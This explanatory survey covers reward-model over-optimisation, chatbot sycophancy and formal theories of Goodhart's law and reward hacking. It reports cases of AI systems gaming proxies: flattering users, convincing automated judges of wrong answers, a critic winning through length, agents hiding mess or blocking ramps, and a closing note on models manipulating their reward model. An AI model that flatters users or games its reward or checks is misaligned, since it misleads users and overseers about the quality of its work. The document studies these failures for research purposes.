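In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight. In the second account, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process, committed to blocking releases over behaviour or personality problems even when trial results look good, and planned an optional early test phase for users. Neither account describes an experiment with the thumbs signal removed, so how much that signal contributed is unknown. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

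### Measuring over-optimisation

To measure how far a chatbot can safely train on a reward model, researchers need to know the true quality of a very large number of answers, and human ratings are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurement by replacing human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each of these smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

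They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The fitted curves were

gold score with best-of-*n* = *d*(*a* − *b* *d*)

gold score with reinforcement learning = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*)

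where *a* sets the early gain and *b* sets how quickly it wears off. With invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, the best-of-*n* score peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5 and is back to zero when *d* is 5. Since the divergence for best-of-*n* is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, the peak comes at about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the form of this curve using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted what happened with up to 60,000.

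Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so they withstood more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000, because with fewer, even large reward models did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance.

This experiment treats the gold model as correct by definition, so the curves measure only the errors a reward model makes in predicting its raters. They leave out any difference between what raters choose and what is good for them. If users prefer flattery, as the thumbs ratings partly suggest, a reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly would still reward it.

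Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They treat answers as independent draws from a normal distribution of quality with standard deviation σ, and prove that

gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)))

*K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If *p* is 1 and *K* is large, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ and a million allow 5.4σ. Developers should therefore let the chatbot move further from its starting point only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons they collect. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, curves of this form explained 97–99% of the variation.

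Training a chatbot directly on the preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model, has the same problem. *RePO* reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits this kind of training, with a different measure of distance and with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

### Where flattery enters training

Many researchers blame preference training for sycophancy, but few had checked for it after the earlier stages of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after pretraining, after instruction tuning (in which the model imitates example answers) and after preference training. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses after each stage, in that order.

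| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 66, 53, 48 | 78, 61, 64 | 59, 51, 45 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71, 92, 92 | 72, 80, 82 | 72, 85, 92 |
| Flatters the user when giving personal advice | 41, 77, 74 | 53, 84, 88 | 48, 75, 74 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Instruction tuning accounted for most of the increase in agreement with opinions and in flattering advice. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers need to choose their training data more carefully at every stage.

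These results are compatible with those of Shapira and colleagues. Training on a reward that favours agreement on some prompts and correction on others can make both more common and leave the average almost unchanged. The study also doesn't test a reward based on live users' ratings, like the one OpenAI had added.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, find two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. They asked 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how far the sentence shifted the answer probabilities. A model changes its answer only if this shift is larger than its original answer's lead over the suggested one. On a log-odds scale, a shift of 2 overturns a lead of 1 but not 3. A model that rarely changes its answer may therefore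 have been more certain at the start.

By this measure, pretrained models already defer to claims in the prompt, and they defer more to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. But they mostly keep their answer when the user replies, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every version that received further training gave way to this objection more often than the pretrained model it was built from. When the objection also named another answer, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones.

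Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that pretrained models gave in to objections most often. They escalated their objections from simple disagreement to arguments and citations, and used a language model to grade the free-form replies. Pretrained models have not learned to hold a conversation, so the result may depend heavily on the form of the test.

### Answers that convince an automated judge

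Many developers now replace human raters with a language model that judges the answers. Mathematics problems are useful for testing such a judge because researchers can hide the correct answers from it and later use them to check its verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the verdicts of a weaker model, Flash Lite. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising.

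They then added a critic, which argued against each solution before the judge decided and received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. But in early experiments, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length, even against correct solutions. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, which also restricted useful criticism.

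Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, reports a more extreme case. A 4-billion-parameter model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers and trained on the verdicts. It had to answer without working through the problem, which kept its accuracy low. Training raised the share of answers it accepted from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose slightly and the acceptance rate did not inflate, so the judge's reward had caused the inflation.

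The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so more accurate models can gain less by exploiting a judge. When the model could reason in full, it was right 84% of the time and the gap was only 8.6 percentage points.

Telling the judge to recompute the solution did not help; it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review, it accepted 1.2% of them. When this kind of judge supplied the reward, wrong answers did not become more convincing during training. The method suits problems with one checkable answer that the judge can usually find, which rules out most personal advice.

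A judge's accuracy on a fixed test also doesn't reliably predict how well it will train a model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained models to write stories, with a 32-billion-parameter gold model as the reference. Judges that reasoned before choosing between two stories agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed test than judges that gave only a verdict. But the verdict-only judges trained better models in seven of eight comparisons.

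In one run with a reasoning judge, the writer's score on a chess-style rating scale peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. The matching run with a verdict-only judge peaked at 961. The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently. The gold model was itself verdict-only, which may have favoured judges like it, and a limited check with a different reference was inconclusive. Larger judges generally helped, even when they were bigger than the writer.

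### Penalties, ensembles, rubrics and fresh comparisons

Gao and colleagues found that the widely used penalty for moving away from the starting model did not measurably improve the gold score at any given distance from that model. The penalty had an effect similar to stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Stopping early helps only if developers know when to stop, and outside an experiment they have no gold score with which to find the peak.

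*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes combining several reward models. If three models score a flattering answer 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, using the lowest score removes most of its advantage. This works only when the models make different mistakes. Zhou combined judges from three model families and accepted an answer only if all three did. The combined judges still accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards.

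A written rubric makes the criteria explicit. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a judge answers yes or no to each criterion and every yes earns a set number of points. A rubric could give 3 points for correcting a false belief and 1 for a considerate tone, so flattery alone would earn little. The judge can still be wrong about whether an answer meets a criterion. Zhou's instruction to recompute failed, which suggests that more detailed directions may not prevent such errors.

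Developers can also collect new comparisons as the chatbot changes, so the reward model learns from the kinds of answer the chatbot now gives. Gao and colleagues predict that splitting reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, adds *b* *d* ln *k* to the gold score. With the invented values above and *d* = 5, four rounds would raise it from 3.4 to 4.8. This assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same in every round. In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation shrank over successive rounds, but the improvement levelled off after three rounds and some over-optimisation always remained. Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable method, although it left less freedom to optimise.

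New comparisons from the same raters would still contain the 60–40 preference for agreement. Shapira and colleagues therefore derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the 60–40 example, subtracting 0.41 exactly cancels the raters' bias. They did not test the correction, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-*n* sampling. The penalty requires a detector for agreement, and a chatbot trained against that detector could learn to endorse beliefs in ways the detector misses, such as mentioning only the evidence in their favour.

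## When a higher score stops meaning a better result

Training on an imperfect score can still improve a model. Zhang's coding models improved even though their tests accepted wrong programs, but chatbots optimised too far against a reward model got worse. Several theorists have worked out conditions under which a rising score stops bringing better results.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four kinds:

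- Regressional: the proxy contains noise, so choosing high scorers also selects for noise. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency*, gets some tall players who aren't good.
- Extremal: a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails outside it. A wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit stops tracking wind damage in the worst storms.
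- Causal: someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. A teacher who raises pupils' marks hasn't taught them anything.
- Adversarial: someone with other goals exploits the proxy. In a well-known story, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money.

The kinds often occur together. Gao and colleagues give an example of the causal kind from chatbots. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to reward length, and the chatbot then writes longer answers that are no more informative.

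### What ordinary noise costs

The regressional effect is the easiest to calculate. Suppose each candidate's true value *G* and the noise *N* are independent and normally distributed, both with mean 0 and variance 1. The score *M* = *G* + *N* has variance 2. Value and noise contribute equally to the score, so on average half of any given score is value:

E(*G* | *M*) = *M*/2

The top 1% of a normal distribution averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the top 1% of scores average 2.67 × 1.41 ≈ 3.77, and those candidates' true values average half that, 1.88. Choosing the top 1% by true value would give an average true value of 2.67.

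Choosing by the proxy therefore gets 71% of the possible gain, and that share stays the same when selection is stricter. The top one in 10,000 candidates by score have an average value of 2.80, compared with 3.96 for the top one in 10,000 by value. The noise reduces the gain, but a higher score still means a better candidate on average.

Manheim and Garrabrant write that this effect "cannot be avoided", whereas *Embedded Agency* suggests it is the easiest kind to beat, using Bayes' rule. Here, Bayes' rule corrects the forecast by halving every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. It improves the choice only when some scores are noisier than others. For example, a score of 3 with a noise variance of 1 implies a value of 1.5, while a score of 2.5 with a noise variance of 0.25 implies a value of 2, so the option with the lower score is the better choice.

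The correlation between score and value is 0.71 among all candidates but only 0.30 within the chosen 1%, so the score is a poor guide to which of these excellent candidates is best. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern benign because value keeps rising as the correlation weakens.

They also allow the noise to depend on the value. If *G* has variance *a*, the noise has variance *b* and their covariance is *c*, a high score *m* corresponds to an average value of about

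*m*(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

When a score is the sum of true value and noise, a higher score predicts more value as long as value varies more than noise. If noise varies more, the relationship can reverse. For example, if value has a variance of 1, noise has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5, each extra point of score predicts a quarter of a point less value in a linear fit.

### When extreme scores are mostly noise

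Normal noise rarely takes extreme values. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. Suppose half of all candidates are good (value 1) and half are bad (value 0). A good candidate scores above a threshold *t* if its noise exceeds *t* − 1, and a bad one does if its noise exceeds *t*. The table shows what share of the candidates scoring above *t* are good, for three kinds of noise with standard deviations close to 1. The power-law noise exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³ for any *x* above 1.

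| Threshold | Normal noise | Exponential noise | Power-law noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

Suppose a score is a candidate's true value plus noise, and good candidates have a value of 1 and bad ones 0. To score above a threshold *t*, a good candidate needs noise above *t* − 1 and a bad one needs noise above *t*. If the noise is exponential with mean 1, the good candidate is 2.7 times as likely to pass at any threshold from 1 upwards, so stricter selection stops helping. If the noise follows a power law, that ratio shrinks towards 1 as the threshold rises. A bad candidate is then almost as likely as a good one to score above 100, so a very high score is hardly any evidence of value.

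*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. If value and noise are independent, the noise meets a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed, and value has a sufficiently lighter tail, then the average value of the selected candidates approaches the average for all candidates as the threshold rises. If the noise is instead light-tailed enough and value has no upper limit, the average value of the selected candidates grows without bound.

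The effect of selecting by score depends on how the tails of value and noise compare, as well as on the noise itself. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that if both follow power laws and value has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and value among top candidates approaches 1. When value is bounded and the noise follows a power law, they find that selection backfires surprisingly early. As a rough guide, a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 shouldn't be used to pick fewer than about half the candidates, and picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

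Heavy tails also weaken the KL penalty that keeps a chatbot near its starting model. Suppose the starting model's rewards follow the power law above, and training makes answers with rewards over 1,000 appear 1% of the time instead of once in a billion. The average reward rises by about 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.15. If training instead makes rewards over a million appear once in 100,000 answers, the average reward rises by the same amount, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. Nearly all the answers are unchanged, so the average true value of the answers may be no higher than before.

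Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails by scoring 30,000 random strings with each and 16,000 chatbot-written strings with one of them. The rewards were mostly consistent with light tails. A search for high-scoring strings found one with a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chatbot was extremely unlikely to write it. Using that string 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13.35. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the researchers' guarantee for light tails assumes that errors don't depend on value, and they expect that real errors do.

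When the error in a score depends on the true value, selecting for higher scores can lower that value rather than just fail to raise it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of value, but its tail is heaviest where value is lowest. Selecting ever higher scores then drives the average value towards minus infinity. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which large errors go with low value and a lighter tail makes value fall faster, so checking how heavy the tail is isn't enough to detect the problem.

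El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system whose users gradually come to like whatever they have been shown. They chose among 100,000 versions using a test that assumed tastes change more slowly than they do. Test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with true user satisfaction, but the version with the best test score, 61,099, had a true satisfaction score of 986. The highest true satisfaction score of any version was 56,539.

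### When improving one reward can lower another

A system that acts can vary its behaviour continuously, so it has far more ways to raise a score than there are in a fixed list of candidates. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when improving a proxy can never make the true reward worse. They call two rewards hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, A and B, where A earns more than B under one reward and less under the other. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

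In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot either cleans or skips each room. A higher proxy score means cleaning at least one more scored room, which makes up for a neglected kitchen. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner.

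If the robot can act at random, even the better proxy fails. A robot that cleans the attic 50% of the time and the kitchen every time scores 0.5 under the proxy and 1.5 under the true reward. If it switches to cleaning the attic 60% of the time and nothing else, it scores 0.6 under both. The switch raises the proxy score by 0.1 and lowers the true reward by 0.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, two rewards are unhackable over all stochastic policies only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. Potential-based shaping keeps the order the same because it adds the same amount to every policy's total reward. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case.

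The proof uses visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's expected reward is

Σ (reward for an action in a state) × (visit count for that action and state)

A policy's expected reward is linear in its visit counts, which measure how often it takes each action in each state. We can therefore picture each reward function as a tilted plane above a map of the possible policies, with height showing expected reward. If the planes for the proxy and true rewards tilt in different directions, then from any point inside the map, some small step raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Policies that can randomize their actions fill the map without gaps, so there is always a policy at the end of such a step. Hacking is impossible only if one plane is level or both tilt the same way. Considering only nearly optimal or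 nearly deterministic policies doesn't rule out hacking, because those sets still contain small areas without gaps.

With a finite set of policies, the map consists of separate points, and there may be no policy in the harmful direction. Skalse and colleagues prove that if at least two of the policies differ in their visit counts, every reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. They find one by gradually tilting the plane until two policies tie, just before they would swap places. The new reward ranks those two policies equally and doesn't reverse the order of any pair.

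Such a proxy exists, but the designers may not have chosen it. Giving the robot 1 point for each room is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. It becomes unsafe if the kitchen is worth 3, because the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, even though they are worth only 2.5.

### Sudden drops

True reward can fall abruptly while proxy reward keeps rising. Skalse and colleagues describe early evidence from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), who hand-wrote proxy rewards for several environments and found hacking in 5 of 9 settings. The two rewards could rise together at first, until the agent's behaviour changed and true reward collapsed. Pan and colleagues also related hacking to how powerfully an agent optimises, so a proxy that works well with a weak agent may fail with a stronger one.

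*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a geometric explanation of why true reward can fall while the proxy rises. The set of possible visit counts, which record how often a policy reaches each state, has flat boundaries because no policy can be in every state at once. Training moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until it reaches a boundary, then follows the boundary in a direction that still raises the proxy. This change of direction may cause true reward to fall.

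Suppose a robot has three hours. Cleaning a room takes two hours, and hiding a room's mess in a cupboard takes one. The proxy counts rooms that look tidy, and the true reward counts rooms that are clean.

| Stage of training | Rooms cleaned | Rooms with hidden mess | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three hours in use | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Proxy at its highest | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

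While the robot has spare time, training increases cleaning and hiding equally. Once it has no spare time left, the only way to raise the proxy score is to hide the mess in two rooms instead of cleaning one.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often these reversals occur in small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states. They varied the environment, the discount factor and the distance between the two rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs. The figure depends on how they sampled the rewards, but it shows that an imperfect proxy often does no damage even under strong optimisation.

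Language models don't necessarily have a sharp threshold either, since the gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments declined smoothly.

### Stopping before the turn

If the designers know roughly how far the proxy's direction differs from the true reward's, they can stop training before true reward falls. Karwowski and colleagues measure the difference as an angle θ between the two rewards, after discarding parts of the rewards that don't affect how policies rank. Training should stop when

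gain in proxy reward / distance moved in visit counts < sin θ × length of the proxy's reward vector

In the tidying example, each room that looks tidy adds 1 to the proxy, so the proxy's reward vector is (1, 1), with length 1.41. The true reward vector is (1, 0), so the angle between them is 45° and the stopping level is 0.71 × 1.41 = 1. At first the proxy rises by 1.41 per unit of distance, which is above the stopping level, so training continues. Along the wall it rises by only 0.45, which is below that level, so training stops with one room clean.

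This rule picks the point on the training path where the worst-case true reward is highest, if the true reward could be any reward within the angle θ of the proxy. The proof assumes that the proxy's gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking, as it does under steepest ascent. The rule kept the true reward from falling in all of the researchers' experiments.

However, the rule can stop too early, because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle could fall, even if the real one would have kept rising. On average, this lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. In the tidying example, the robot could have cleaned a room and a half. The designers also have to estimate visit counts, which takes a lot of computation in large environments, and they lose the guarantee if they underestimate θ.

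### Staying close to known behaviour

Designers usually have some ordinary behaviour in mind, which *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls the reference policy, and they pick a proxy that tracks their purpose under that policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys when people drive normally. When the researchers trained self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps. This sped up traffic on the motorway, but the cars on the ramps never arrived.

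One definition of reward hacking applies to *r*-correlated proxies, whose correlation with the true reward is a positive number *r* across the situations and actions that occur under a reference policy. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Avoiding hacking in this sense is a lower standard than unhackability, because a proxy can misrank some options and still produce a policy that improves on the reference.

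Their main theorem limits the damage. If we measure gains over the reference policy in standard deviations of each reward,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/*r*) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)]

Here χ² measures how far the new policy's visit frequencies have moved from the reference policy's. It is the average of (new frequency / reference frequency − 1) over what the new policy does. The theorem requires the reference policy to have some chance of doing anything the new policy might do.

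When *r* = 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1, a χ² of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the same proxy gain requires a χ² of 4, the bound falls to −0.25, which no longer rules out hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train on the proxy minus a penalty for χ².

This penalty is much larger than KL for rare extremes. In the earlier chatbot example, making a one-in-a-billion reward appear 1% of the time gave a KL divergence of 0.15, but χ² would be about 100,000. Penalising visit counts also detects changes that build up over time. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changes the policy's actions but eventually pushes the patient's blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

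Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty in three environments that Pan and colleagues had used. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
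| Proxy with χ² penalty on visit counts | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The χ² penalty prevented hacking in all three tasks. It achieved most of the available improvement in traffic and glucose control, but only about a tenth in the pandemic simulation. The table also overstates how well both penalties work, because it shows results at the penalty strength that produced the best true reward. Designers who can't measure true reward would have to choose the strength some other way.

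The theorem suggests a penalty strength based on *r*, but a penalty can't guarantee improvement when the reference policy rarely does anything good. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition and also assumes that the true reward is hidden.

### Is gaming unavoidable?

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and "so cannot be safely optimized". They recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it. On this reading, every imperfect proxy can be gamed, and designers can only limit how hard a system optimises the proxy or which policies the system can adopt.

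The theorem's claim is narrow because a proxy counts as hackable if it misranks even one pair of policies, even when the difference is tiny or training would never reach either policy. The paper acknowledges that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Arunkumar and colleagues built a verifier from an outdated policy. It was often wrong, yet training on it did no measurable harm.

A proxy can also be hackable but nearly harmless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves that if a proxy is within ε of the true value for every policy in a finite set, the policy with the highest proxy score has a true value at most 2ε below that of the best policy. The best policy's true value is at most ε above its proxy score. That score is no higher than the highest proxy score, which is at most ε above the true value of the policy that earned it. So if every score is accurate to within 2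 points, choosing the policy with the highest score gives a true value at most 4 points below the best available.

It is hard to establish that the error is small for every policy. As with the robot detectors, accuracy on existing behaviour is weak evidence of accuracy on the new behaviour that strong optimisation produces. The stopping rule requires an upper bound on the angle, and the results on tails require facts about errors too rare to appear in most samples. Laidlaw and colleagues require less, because designers can estimate the correlation by labelling the reference policy's behaviour.

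Limiting optimisation is therefore the better-supported remedy when a good reference policy exists and a modest improvement would be enough. In the power-law example, choosing at random among candidates who score above 2 gives an 89% chance of a good one, while requiring a score above 100 reduces that chance to 51%. However, stronger limits also rule out more of the unfamiliar but useful behaviour that designers may want from training.

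These guarantees also assume that the relationship between behaviour and score stays fixed while the system trains. Gao and colleagues warn that their over-optimisation curves may not hold for a model that can deliberately manipulate its reward model, which the models they tested could not do. A correlation estimated beforehand would be equally unreliable if the system could change how people measure its results.
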